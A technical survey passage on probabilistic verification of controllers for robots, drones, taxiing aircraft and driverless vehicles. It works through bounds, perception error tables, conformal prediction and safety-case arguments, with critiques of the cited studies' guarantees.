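Delgrange and colleagues train a policy for each direction of exit from a room, together with a small finite model of the room. The model's quality depends on its transition loss L, the average difference between its next-state probabilities and the simulator's. L ranges from 0, for a perfect model, to 1.

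The planner uses discounted values instead of ordinary success probabilities. A run that reaches its exit after k steps counts as γ^k, where γ is the discount factor, and a run that fails counts as 0. If the agent crosses one room in i steps and the next in j steps, the product of the two values is γ^(i+j), which is the correct value for the whole journey. The planner can therefore multiply these values as if they were probabilities. They never exceed the true success probability and are often far below it. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after exactly 50 steps has a value of only 0.605.

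The average error in a policy's value is at most γ · L / (1 − γ), but this average covers only the states that the policy visits in training. A planner may send the agent through different doors than in training, so the agent may meet the adversaries in different places. Delgrange and colleagues prove that a bound still exists if the starting states in training include all the starting states that occur in use.

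Their bound contains a factor that can become very large. When the same entry states occur in training and in use, this factor is the largest ratio between an entry state's probabilities in the two settings, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 100 states, the factor is about 14,000.

Even without this factor, the guarantee is too loose to be useful for their experiment. The measured losses were between 0.48 and 0.78 with γ = 0.99, so the bound on the average error is between 48 and 77, although no value can exceed 1. For the bound to be 0.05, L would have to be about 0.0005.

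The table compares the values the high-level model predicted with those in simulation. The agent loses a life when it meets an adversary or runs out of time.

| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Success rate | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 0.547 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 9 | 3 | 11 | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 3 | 23 | 0.493 | 0.176 | 0.0078 |
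| 25 | 5 | 23 | 0.567 | 0.346 | 0.0083 |
| 49 | 7 | 47 | 0.027 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |

The predictions are too high in every row, 1.8 times the observed value in the first and about 760 times in the last, although Delgrange and colleagues describe the two sets of values as close. Someone who relied on the high-level model would have expected the agent to do much better than it did.

An ordinary deep learning agent did not learn to reach the target in the nine-room game, even with extra rewards for getting closer. The layered controller often reached it with only four low-level policies, one for each direction, and the same policies also worked fairly well with 25 rooms.

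### Planners that need memory

A planner may have to keep track of how the agent entered a room. Delgrange and colleagues give the example of a room with four neighbours and one bad state. The agent enters from the north and needs to leave to the south, but the low-level policy for the south exit would take it through the bad state. The planner has to send it west first, then east when it comes back, and the agent can safely go south only after it returns from the east.

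The agent is in the same room each time, but the planner has to choose a different exit. A planner whose only input was the current room could not do this. If it always chose the south exit, the agent would reach the bad state, and if it always chose the west exit, the agent would never reach its goal.

Delgrange and colleagues prove that remembering the previous room is enough for their rooms. The high-level model then has one state for each direction in which the agent can pass through each door. A square map of nine rooms has 24 such states and one of 49 rooms has 168, plus a failure state each. The model of Neary and colleagues can do without extra memory because its states represent groups of entry states rather than whole rooms. Two doors lead to different high-level states if different policies can start there.

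The same problem arises with anything else that affects a policy's chance of success, such as the battery charge. If a policy crosses a room with probability 0.99 on a full battery but only 0.6 on a nearly empty one, a high-level model that ignores the battery has to use 0.6 every time. Adding the charge to the model's state gives a better bound but increases the number of contracts to check.

### Refining only the parts that matter

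*Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (Junges and Spaan, 2022) presents a method that reduces the work of analysing a model with many similar parts. Each part, or sub-model, has exactly one entry state, so the method doesn't have to average over several. A robot that can enter the same room by two doors therefore needs two sub-models for that room. This requirement leads to a large number of sub-models, and the method saves time by analysing only some of them precisely.

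The program starts with rough lower and upper bounds on the result of each sub-model. It uses these ranges instead of exact numbers in the high-level model to compute a range for the whole system. If this range is too wide, the program analyses one or more sub-models in greater detail and recomputes it. The user can stop at any time because the true answer always lies within the current range.

In a small example by Junges and Spaan, a device sends a token over an unreliable channel three times. Each transmission needs two successful attempts, one for the token and one for the acknowledgement. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and takes one unit of time, a transmission takes 2/p units on average. The channel starts with p = 0.5, and after each transmission p is multiplied by either 0.8 or 1.25, with equal probability.

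The lowest possible p is 0.32 and the highest is 0.78, so any transmission takes between 2.56 and 6.25 units on average. Three of them take between 7.68 and 18.75. To narrow this range, the program can treat channels with p up to 0.4 separately from those with p of at least 0.5. The averages are then between 5 and 6.25 for the slower channels and between 2.56 and 4 for the faster ones. Weighting them by their probabilities gives a total between 9.51 and 13.69, and the exact answer is 12.30. (Junges and Spaan give 10.12 to 14.25 for this step, apparently because they assign the slow channel a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4 in the third round.)

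The program used a template in which p is a parameter, so it could handle a whole range of values in a single calculation instead of analysing the five values of p separately. The same approach would suit a robot whose motors slowly wear out, since the problem of crossing a room changes little from one day to the next.

Rough bounds are often enough to verify a safety requirement. Suppose a route passes through ten rooms and its total risk must be at most 0.02. A quick analysis gives a bound of 0.001 for each of eight rooms and 0.01 for each of the other two, for a total of 0.028. If a closer analysis lowers the bound for each of those two rooms to 0.003, the total falls to 0.014 and the other eight rooms need no further analysis.

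Junges and Spaan assume that the best policy within each sub-model is also best for the whole system. This assumption can fail when the designer is still looking for a policy, because the quickest way through one room may lead to a bad position in the next. It holds when the low-level policies are already fixed, because the sub-models then contain no choices.

*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs via Hierarchical Block Decomposition* (Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou, 2025) presents SHARP, a tool that divides the calculation rather than the controller. SHARP splits a large MDP into blocks and runs value iteration on one block at a time, keeping the values of neighbouring states fixed. It then updates those values and repeats the process. It can also split blocks further if their values vary widely.

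On simulated warehouses with about one million states, SHARP was up to 1.7 times as fast as the best PRISM setting in the main comparison. It took 65 seconds to find the smallest expected number of steps in a warehouse with one wall, while PRISM took 113. However, SHARP used about three times as much memory as PRISM, between 17 and 20 GB. PRISM was faster at computing the maximum probability of reaching the goal in smaller warehouses with 262,000 states.

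All the SHARP results in this comparison used a maximum depth of 1. At that setting, the published algorithm never splits the initial blocks, so the speedup came from processing the blocks separately, not from adaptive refinement.

SHARP's results matched PRISM's to within 0.02 steps, and its probabilities matched to the printed precision. However, SHARP stops value iteration by the usual rule, with a tolerance of one in a million, so a verifier who needs a sound upper bound on risk should check the final values with a certificate. Unlike contracts, the blocks have values that depend on neighbouring blocks, so a verifier cannot reuse a block's result in another warehouse.

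### A planner above a tracking controller

A quadcopter's state usually has 12 variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. With 20 values for each variable, an MDP that includes all 12 would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ states, while an MDP for position alone would have 8,000. Engineers can therefore plan a route with dynamic programming methods, such as value iteration, and leave the other variables to a tracking controller.

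The tracking controller is often a model predictive controller. It calculates the best commands for a short period ahead, carries out the first, and repeats the calculation from the new state. This lets it account for the drone's speed and tilt without a table of every combination.

The planner needs a bound on the drone's error, which is its distance from the position it is told to follow, called the reference. Suppose the controller removes a fifth of this error along one axis at each step, while wind adds at most 0.05 m. By the same argument as for the corridor robot, an error that starts at or below 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 m never exceeds 0.25 m. The planner can treat the drone as a point if it enlarges every obstacle by this distance plus the drone's radius. A drone with a 0.3 m radius therefore needs a gap of at least 1.1 m between two shelves.

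The tracking bound is a contract whose entry and exit sets are the same. If the error is at most 0.25 m when the planner begins a move, it is also at most 0.25 m at the end, so the planner can chain any number of moves without weakening the bound. For a real quadcopter, the set would also have to limit velocity, tilt and rotation, because a drone whose position error is within the bound can still be about to exceed it.

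The contract also has to limit how the planner moves the reference, and the planner's MDP must contain only moves within these limits. If the planner can shift the reference by 0.02 m per step without sending the change to the controller in advance, the largest error becomes (0.05 + 0.02)/0.2 = 0.35 m, and the gap has to be 1.3 m wide. If it suddenly moves the reference by half a metre, the error can reach 0.75 m.

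A predictive controller also has to solve its optimisation problem at every step, or it has no new command. Designers can ensure this by requiring each short plan to end in an invariant set, such as a stable hover, with enough margin for wind. The drone can then follow the rest of its old plan and hover, so at least one valid plan exists at the next step. A new reference can invalidate this argument, so the controller should keep the old reference until it has found a valid plan for the new one.

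If the wind has no known maximum, the lower layer can only bound the error with some probability. For example, an analysis may show that the error stays below 0.25 m during a move with probability at least 0.9999 from every permitted starting state. The planner has to add up the risks from each move, even if its route avoids every enlarged obstacle. Over 1,000 moves, the total risk is at most 0.1.

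A tracking bound may be too difficult to prove for a racing drone, which flies close to its physical limits. Engineers can instead estimate one by sampling. If they simulate 1,000 independent flights through a gate from random starting states and the largest tracking error is 0.25 m, they can say with 99 per cent confidence that at most 0.46 per cent of such flights would have a larger error.

This result applies to new flights with the same controller and simulator, from starting states chosen in the same way, but not to the worst starting state. On a course with ten gates, the risks would add up to 4.6 per cent, but only if the drone arrived at each gate with the same distribution of speeds and angles as in the test. A sharp turn before a gate could change that distribution.

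Simulating 1,000 whole laps would solve this problem, because each flight would arrive at the later gates as it does in a race. If no error exceeded 0.25 m, the limit of 0.46 per cent would apply to a complete lap. But it would apply only to that course, so moving a single gate would require new tests.

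## Errors in the model and in perception

The policy "rest when hot" has a hard bound because, in the motor's table, a hot motor never overheats while it rests. Suppose that this is slightly wrong. The cooling fan occasionally jams, so a resting hot motor overheats with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise becomes warm. The recursion for failure within a time limit is then

x_k(hot) = 0.001 + 0.999 · x_{k−1}(warm)

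x_k(warm) = 0.8 · x_{k−1}(warm) + 0.2 · x_{k−1}(hot)

x_k(cool) = 0.8 · x_{k−1}(cool) + 0.2 · x_{k−1}(warm)

After 100 sweeps, the value for cool is 0.0156, so the real motor has a 1.6 per cent chance of overheating within 100 steps. A rough count gives the same answer. Once warmed up, the motor spends an average of 5 steps warm and then 1 step hot, so it rests while hot about every sixth step. Allowing for the cool start, this happens an average of 15.7 times in 100 steps, with a 0.001 risk of overheating each time. Without a deadline, the motor is certain to overheat, after about 6,000 steps on average.

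A hard bound depends only on the zeros in the table, so an error in any other probability would not have affected it. The proof for "rest when hot" depends on three zeros, which are the probabilities of going straight to overheated from each of the three safe states. A reviewer can ask for a list of these zeros and a physical reason for each, such as a fuse that cuts the power. Observation alone cannot establish that a probability is zero, however many rests pass without an accident.

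### Bounds for a range of probabilities

Robust verification replaces each uncertain probability with an interval and computes the worst case. The model is again an interval MDP, but here the intervals describe what the engineers do not know, whereas earlier they came from dividing space into cells. Let U(s, a) be the set of all distributions over next states that respect the intervals for action a in state s. The robust Bellman equation is

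V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′) }

The policy picks the action, and then an adversary picks the probabilities that make it turn out worst. For the risk under a fixed policy π, only the adversary has a choice:

x_k(s) = max over p in U(s, π(s)) of Σ p(s′) · x_{k−1}(s′)

Suppose cool and warm motors heat up with probability between 0.1 and 0.3 when they work, and a resting hot motor overheats with probability between 0 and 0.001. The adversary always picks the upper end of each interval, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.022 within 100 steps. No hard bound exists, because the probability that a resting hot motor overheats can be positive.

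In these equations, the adversary chooses probabilities separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity, and may choose differently on every visit. Rectangularity lets value iteration solve the problem one state at a time. Because the choices can change between visits, the bound also covers probabilities that drift within their intervals as the motor ages.

The bound can be too pessimistic when one unknown cause affects several states. For example, suppose a robot crosses two ledges and slips on each with probability 0.1. Only a slip to the left is fatal on the first ledge, and only a slip to the right is fatal on the second. The robot pulls to one side, but the direction and strength of the pull are unknown. Any fixed pull that makes one ledge more dangerous makes the other less dangerous, so the total risk is at most 0.1. An adversary that can choose the slip direction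 separately at each ledge sends the robot left on the first and right on the second, which gives a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Engineers can avoid this by making the pull a parameter shared by both states, but finding the exact worst case is then much harder in general.

### Intervals from data

If a warm motor works 1,000 times and becomes hot 200 times, the estimated probability is 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of

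± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

around the estimate, where n is the number of observations and δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 this is ± 0.043, so the interval runs from 0.157 to 0.243. Halving its width takes four times as many observations. A transition that never occurred in n observations also needs an interval, with an upper limit of about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. A program that enters 0 instead has created exactly the kind of zero that breaks a proof.

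The 95 per cent confidence level applies to each interval separately. In a model with 100 separately estimated intervals, the chance that all of them are right could be as low as 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. Setting δ to 0.0005 for each interval restores 95 per cent confidence in the whole set and widens the interval in the example above to ± 0.064.

The confidence level accounts only for random sampling error, not for errors from using data collected on a different motor, or in winter for a machine that runs in summer. It also doesn't account for errors from using a single "hot" state for motors that have been hot for a minute and motors that have been hot for an hour, if they behave differently.

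### TaxiNet and the taxiing aircraft

The policy has so far always known the true state. A system that relies on a camera acts on an estimate, and its errors become part of the closed loop. If perception reports state ŝ with probability α(s, ŝ) when the true state is s, the system moves from s to s′ with probability

Σ α(s, ŝ) · P(s′ | s, π(ŝ))

where the sum runs over all estimates ŝ.

Nobody can write down a realistic probability for every possible camera image. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the camera and the neural network with a measured table of α. The paper studies an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images of 360 by 200 pixels. The model has five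 positions and three headings. The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 m from the centre line or points more than 35 degrees away from it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers. For the heading, the results were:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
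| left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

In this model, an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead would stay there forever if its perception were perfect. The measured perception errors make it turn off course at 39 per cent of the steering decisions it makes there.

A run-time check reduces the danger. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet's internal values that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. If an image triggers a rule, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it aborts. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 per cent passed. Multiplying out the published transition probabilities for ten steering decisions gives the following risks, if the system can retake images until one passes:

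| Failure within ten decisions | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the taxiway | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| turns too far | 9.6% | 4.5% |

Even with the check, these risks are far too high for an aircraft. The analysis is still useful because it shows where the risks come from. TaxiNet misclassifies a right-hand heading as left in 211 images, and the controller then steers further to the right.

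The table of α is an estimate, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the risks with a tool called FACT. They could not go beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours, and they left out every transition that did not occur in the data. For example, none of the 398 images from the far left of the taxiway was read as coming from the right. By the 3/n rule, the probability of this error could still be as high as 0.75 per cent, and the error would usually steer the aircraft straight off the taxiway. The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent, although glare could spoil both estimates at once.

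### Controllers that use the result of a check

The TaxiNet system discards images that fail the check. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, instead pass the result of the check to the controller, which can react to it. Their method, DeepDECS, measures a separate error table for each combination of check results.

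The TaxiNet counts show why this helps. Among images with a straight heading, the network was right in 73 per cent of those that passed the check and in 48 per cent of those that failed. A DeepDECS controller could steer normally after a pass and slow down after a failure.

DeepDECS builds a Markov chain whose states include the true situation, a neural network's estimate of it and the results of checks on that estimate, and leaves the controller's choices open as parameters. It then searches for settings that offer the best trade-offs between other goals while meeting fixed requirements, such as a probability of at least 0.75 of finishing a mission without a collision. Calinescu and colleagues applied it in simulation to a robot that must avoid another moving agent and to a car that must keep its driver attentive. Their two checks examined the network's confidence and whether small changes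 to the input alter its estimate.

If the measured frequencies are exact, adding a check provably never makes the best achievable controller worse. But they are exact only in the limit of an infinitely large test set. With n checks, the same images must fill 2ⁿ tables, so each new check also makes the estimates noisier.

### The conformal shield

Conformal prediction turns a single estimate into a set that contains the true state with a chosen probability. For example, 999 labelled images that were not used in training can serve as calibration data. Each image gets a score that is high when the network assigned the true state a low probability. If a new image comes from the same source, the score of its true state is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the 950th smallest calibration score with a probability of at most 0.05. The prediction set for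 the new image contains every state whose score does not exceed that calibration score.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combine prediction sets with a safety filter. The filter is first defined for perfect perception. It allows an action in a state if taking that action, followed by the best possible actions, keeps the risk of failure within five steps to at most λ. During operation, the filter allows an action only if it is permitted in every state of the prediction set, so the system gets stuck if no action qualifies.

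The shield was tested on a simulated wheeled robot that follows a taxiway, with the same 15 combinations of position and heading as in the TaxiNet study. Of the 5,500 images, 15 per cent were used for calibration and another 15 per cent for testing. The required coverage was set to 0.95, 0.99 or 0.995 and λ to 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1, and each run lasted up to 30 steps. PRISM was used to compute the probabilities that the robot would fail, get stuck or complete the run.

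Higher coverage made failure less likely but produced larger sets, so the robot got stuck more often. At a coverage of 0.95, it rarely got stuck and completed more runs than a robot whose filter used a single estimate, but it completed fewer at the higher settings. For an aircraft on a taxiway, getting stuck may only mean stopping and calling for help.

The experiment shows a benefit, but it does not give the shielded robot a proven bound, for several reasons:

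- A coverage of 0.95 applies to one image. If errors were independent, all 30 sets in a run would contain the true state with a probability of only 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent.
- Coverage is an average over states. In the TaxiNet data, 3.6 per cent of images come from the far left, so a predictor could miss every one of them and still reach 95 per cent overall.
- The shield changes which states the robot visits, and so which images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that calibration data from an unshielded system do not establish their intended guarantee, and suggest collecting new data with the shield in place.

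One proven bound assumes perfect perception. If the system starts safely and never gets stuck, its probability of failing within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.1 and n = 30, the bound is 0.958, which is too loose to be useful.

### Unknown dynamics

The perception studies still rely on a model of how the vehicle moves. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, learn the motion from data and use conformal prediction to allow for the errors of the learned model. Their method has three steps:

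1. Train a neural network to predict the next state from the present state and action.
2. Record 1,000 runs of the real system under the policy, and measure how far it strays from the prediction at each step. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a tube around the predicted path that contains the whole run with probability 0.9.
3. Draw 2,000 new starting states, compute the tube from each, and count how many tubes avoid all unsafe states.

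If a share v of the N tubes is safe, their theorem bounds the probability of a safe run from below by

( v − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) ) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

where α is the chance that a run leaves its tube and δ allows for unlucky starting states. Ma and colleagues use α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000. Even if every tube is safe, the bound is then 0.970 · 0.9 · 0.95 ≈ 0.829, so the method at these settings cannot rule out a failure in every sixth run. A bound of 0.99 would require α and δ of about 0.0033 and roughly 290,000 starting states.

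The theorem also assumes that the tube's coverage holds from every starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction provides it only on average. This gap is easy to repair by subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α, because a run can fail only if its tube touches an unsafe state or the run leaves the tube. In the best case, this lowers the product of the first two factors from 0.873 to 0.870.

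Ma and colleagues also present ReCORS, a method that trains policies to make the tubes narrow and safe, and compare it with five other learning methods in seven simulated tasks. In the cartpole task, ReCORS had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the other methods had one beyond 20 steps. In the drone tasks, two of the other methods had guarantees as long as those of ReCORS, but only because their policies kept the drone almost where it was.

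The simplest version of the tube divides α equally among the steps. With 1,000 recorded runs, it can cover at most 100 steps, because beyond that even the largest recorded error is too small to serve as the tube's radius. The method also requires exact knowledge of the current state, so it cannot yet replace the perception analysis for a system that depends on a camera. The runs must come from the final policy, so retraining the policy requires new runs.

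### When operation differs from the calibration data

All of these statistical guarantees assume that conditions in operation match those in the data. Suppose a network misreads 2 per cent of daylight images and half of the images taken at dusk. If 1 per cent of the test images were taken at dusk, the measured error rate is 2.5 per cent. If an airport uses the system mostly in winter and 40 per cent of its images are taken at dusk, the rate rises to 21 per cent. Testing more images from the original mixture would narrow the confidence interval around 2.5 per cent but would not reveal the higher error rate at the airport.

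Engineers can look for such conditions before deployment. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a Berkeley team tested an early version of TaxiNet that Boeing had supplied without describing its training images. The team varied the conditions in a flight simulator and let the network steer for 30 seconds at a time. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line, much stricter than the later limit of 8 m. If such tests reveal a condition with more errors, engineers can give it its own table of α.

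During operation, the system can monitor part of the assumption without knowing the true state. In the TaxiNet data, 17.9 per cent of images failed the run-time check. If 250 of the next 1,000 images fail, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase, unless many of the images show the same scene. But a camera that has shifted slightly on its mount may produce clear images that pass the check and lead to wrong estimates. Detecting this requires occasionally comparing the estimates with an independent measurement of position, such as GPS.

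The TaxiNet model also assumes that errors at successive steps are independent. Suppose a car hits an obstacle if its detector misses the obstacle in five consecutive images, and the detector misses 10 per cent of images. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing it in five given images is 0.00001. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8, because the light and the viewpoint barely change, the probability is 0.1 · 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.041. The accuracy measured on separate images is the same in both cases, so a test must use sequences of images to tell them apart.

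In *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) build this dependence into a model of emergency braking, where the chance of detecting the obstacle depends on its distance and on the most recent detections. To keep the analysis fast, they assume that some states are always safer than others, such as those further from the obstacle, and drop transitions to the safer states. The resulting bound is valid only if this assumption holds everywhere. They note that it can fail, because a car slightly closer to the obstacle may see it better. In their experiments, the estimates were still conservative.

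Assumptions about motion are easier to monitor if the system can observe its state. With the tubes of Ma and colleagues, about 10 runs in 100 should leave the tube. If 20 or more do, the assumptions are probably wrong, since that would happen by chance only about 0.2 per cent of the time. A run that leaves its tube may still be safe, so these exits can serve as an early warning. There is no such warning for the motor's missing transition, because the first sign of it is the accident. A monitor would have to look for an earlier sign, such as a hot motor that cools more slowly than usual.

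Another approach makes no assumption about error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate which sequences of estimates keep the taxiing aircraft safe, even if every estimate is wrong. A monitor aborts if TaxiNet's outputs deviate from these sequences. For a model with three positions and three headings, the monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and the aircraft. With 101 positions, the monitor has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute.

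This is a hard bound on leaving the taxiway or turning too far, provided that aborting is safe. However, the probability of an abort tends to 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. The proof also depends heavily on the model of the aircraft's motion, in which every command has exactly one result. Since the starting position is known, the commands alone determine where the aircraft is, and the monitor's 7 states match the 7 safe combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. The monitor in effect tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning, so a gust of wind or a skidding wheel would move the aircraft off its predicted path without changing the monitor's state. Checking the motion model, too, therefore requires an independent position sensor.

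## Verification results in a safety case

A regulator or site owner deciding whether a vehicle may operate needs more than a bound on a model. In some industries the developer must present a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). A verification result can serve as evidence in a safety case, but the developer must also show that the result applies to the real vehicle.

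### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, name requirements, arguments and evidence as the main elements of a safety case. The requirements appear as claims, such as "the cart does not hit people". The evidence includes proofs, test records and site surveys. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claims, usually by splitting each claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly.

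Every claim also has a context. According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), developers set it by drawing a system boundary around the parts of the world they are responsible for and specifying an operational design domain, the environmental conditions in which the system is meant to work. A boundary that is too narrow leaves some risks unaddressed, while one that is too wide makes developers answer for risks they cannot control. An MDP usually extends beyond this boundary because its transition probabilities describe pedestrians and road surfaces as well as the vehicle. Developers can redesign weak brakes, but they can only observe the pedestrians or restrict where the vehicle goes.

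Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard type of diagram. Claims appear as "goals", and arrows connect each goal to the narrower goals or evidence that support it. Other arrows connect goals to their context. A diamond marks a line of argument that the developer has not yet worked out.

### A safety case for a driverless cart

Suppose a driverless cart carries parts across a factory hall where people walk. Every half second, an MDP policy sets the cart's speed to 0, 1 or 2 m/s. Analysts have proved that in the MDP model, the probability of reaching an unsafe state during one trip is at most 10⁻⁶. The developer wants to claim that on any trip in this hall, the probability that the moving cart touches a person is at most 10⁻⁶.

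The proof is about a Markov chain and the claim is about a hall. The claim follows only with five further supports:

| Support | Suitable evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The bound excludes the hazard | A hazard analysis that matches every kind of contact to unsafe states | The load sticks out 30 cm beyond the modelled outline |
| The model covers the operating conditions | Braking tests, a site survey, measured walking speeds | Oil on the floor doubles the braking distance |
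| The computation is correct | A certificate and a verified checker | Value iteration stops too early |
| The deployed policy is the verified one | Checksums, a comparison of the installed software with the table | The motor controller expects km/h instead of m/s |
| The system detects violated assumptions | Trials with deliberate faults, a calculation of reaction time | A dirty sensor reports an empty aisle |

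The choice of unsafe states needs care because the model records positions only every half second. If people walk at up to 1.5 m/s, the distance between a person and the cart can change at up to 3.5 m/s. Every moment is within a quarter of a second of a recorded one, so the true distance can be up to 0.875 m less than the nearest recorded distance. The model should therefore count any distance of up to 0.875 m as unsafe while the cart is moving. The claim leaves out some accidents, such as a worker tripping over the parked cart, and these need claims of their own.

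If the model does not cover some operating conditions, the developer can extend it or restrict the use of the cart. A rule against driving on wet floors makes wet-floor braking tests unnecessary, but the safety case then needs evidence that someone enforces the rule. Operating conditions also include traffic. If the model assumes four encounters with people per trip but a trip during a shift change has 40, the risk could be about ten times the bound.

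A certificate can show that the computation is correct for the model file, but not that the file itself is free of errors, such as two swapped columns. To catch such errors, a second team could build the model independently from the same description and compare the transition probabilities.

A checksum shows that the installed table is identical to the verified one, but not that the software reads it correctly. Because the table is finite, the developer can test this by running the installed software on every entry. At a millisecond per entry, 200,000 entries take less than four minutes.

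The safety case must show that a monitor detects faults reliably and early enough for the cart to stop. If engineers inject 299 faults of a certain kind and the monitor detects them all, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it detects at least 99 per cent of such faults. If the monitor reacts within half a second and the cart brakes at 1 m/s², the cart travels 3 m before it stops. Meanwhile a person walking towards it covers 3.75 m, so the cart must detect the fault while the person is at least 6.75 m away.

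### Faults between the policy and the wheels

Even if the software reads every table entry correctly, another program may carry out the action wrongly. In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) studied one such program, the Lateral State Manager, which was under development at Zenuity, an autonomous-driving software company. When a planner requests a lane change, the program manages the steps of the manoeuvre. An earlier study had found that the car could signal right, check for traffic on the right, and then move left.

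Selvaraj and colleagues checked the requirement that the car always changes lane to the side it has indicated. They translated the program by hand into a state machine with 76 locations and 20 variables, then combined it with a state machine for the requirement. The combined machine had 1,522,117 reachable states. The tool Supremica found a violation in less than a second and produced a sequence of 43 events leading to it.

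Checking every entry of a policy table would not have revealed this fault, because the fault depends on the order of events. The safety case also has to cover all the software between the policy and the motors, because that software is part of the deployed system.

Translating the software into a formal model by hand can introduce errors. In the thesis *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, Selvaraj (2022) presents a way to learn such models automatically from the software and tests it in a proof of concept. Selvaraj also concludes that developers need to combine several formal methods to prove an automated driving system correct.

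Selvaraj also examines modelling errors that can make a faulty controller appear safe. One is an environment that never challenges the controller. If no pedestrian in the model ever steps into the road, a controller that never brakes passes verification. Another can occur when the model discards every run that breaks an assumption. If a faulty controller always breaks the assumption before it causes a crash, the model discards every crash and the proof succeeds.

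An analyst can check whether an MDP leaves out a danger by replacing the policy with an obviously dangerous one, such as driving at full speed at all times, and recalculating the risk. If the calculated risk stays near zero, the danger is probably missing from the model.

### Dividing a requirement among components

Krook and colleagues show how a proof can support dividing a requirement among components. Their example is a car that must avoid pedestrians, with separate components for sensing, planning and acting. The example starts from limits of one impact below 10 km/h per 100,000 hours of driving and one above 40 km/h per billion hours. On urban roads with a speed of 50 km/h, they assume that the car encounters a pedestrian on the road once in 1,000 hours. At most 1,000/100,000, or 1 per cent, of these encounters may therefore end in an impact below 10 km/h.

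An earlier method applied such limits to a finished car. In one example, simulations show that 5 per cent of encounters at 60 km/h end in an impact at 10 to 20 km/h. If there is one encounter every 10,000 hours, there is one such impact every 200,000 hours. This is five times as often as the limit allows, so the car has to drive more slowly. The method can show that a car is not good enough, but it can't show how good each component has to be.

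Krook and colleagues instead begin with a stricter requirement that contains no probabilities: the car never hits a pedestrian. They then write down what each part must do for this to be provable. In simplified form:

- Sensing: if a pedestrian is within range, the estimated position is at most ε further away than the true position.
- Planning: if the situation is not safe, request maximum braking.
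- Acting: the car's acceleration exceeds the requested value by at most δ.
- Environment: pedestrians cross at speeds between 0 and 10.

A machine-checked proof would establish that an impact can occur only if at least one of the four conditions is violated. If the environment condition always holds, the probability of an impact is at most the sum of the three components' violation probabilities. For a total of 0.01, the developer could allow 0.006 for sensing, 0.001 for planning and 0.003 for acting. The sum is an upper bound whether or not the violations are independent.

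This saves testing effort. Engineers can check much of the sensing condition on recorded drives before the other components exist, and the recordings remain useful when the planner changes. The acting component still needs tests in a moving car, but engineers can run them without the other components.

But a budget of 0.01 is too large, because the proof does not bound the car's speed when a violation leads to an impact. On the same road, at most one in a million encounters may end in an impact above 40 km/h. Unless the developer has evidence that violations cause only slow impacts, the three components have to share a budget of 10⁻⁶. A second proof with weaker conditions would help. If it showed that any impact is below 10 km/h as long as the sensing error is at most 3ε, errors between ε and 3ε could use the 0.01 budget, and only errors above 3ε would count towards the 10⁻⁶ budget.

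The example includes no evidence for the environment condition. Read literally, the condition also excludes a pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road, because their speed would be negative. Krook and colleagues leave validating the condition to others and present the whole argument as an illustration, with abstract models and an assumed proof. They write that case studies of complex systems are still needed.

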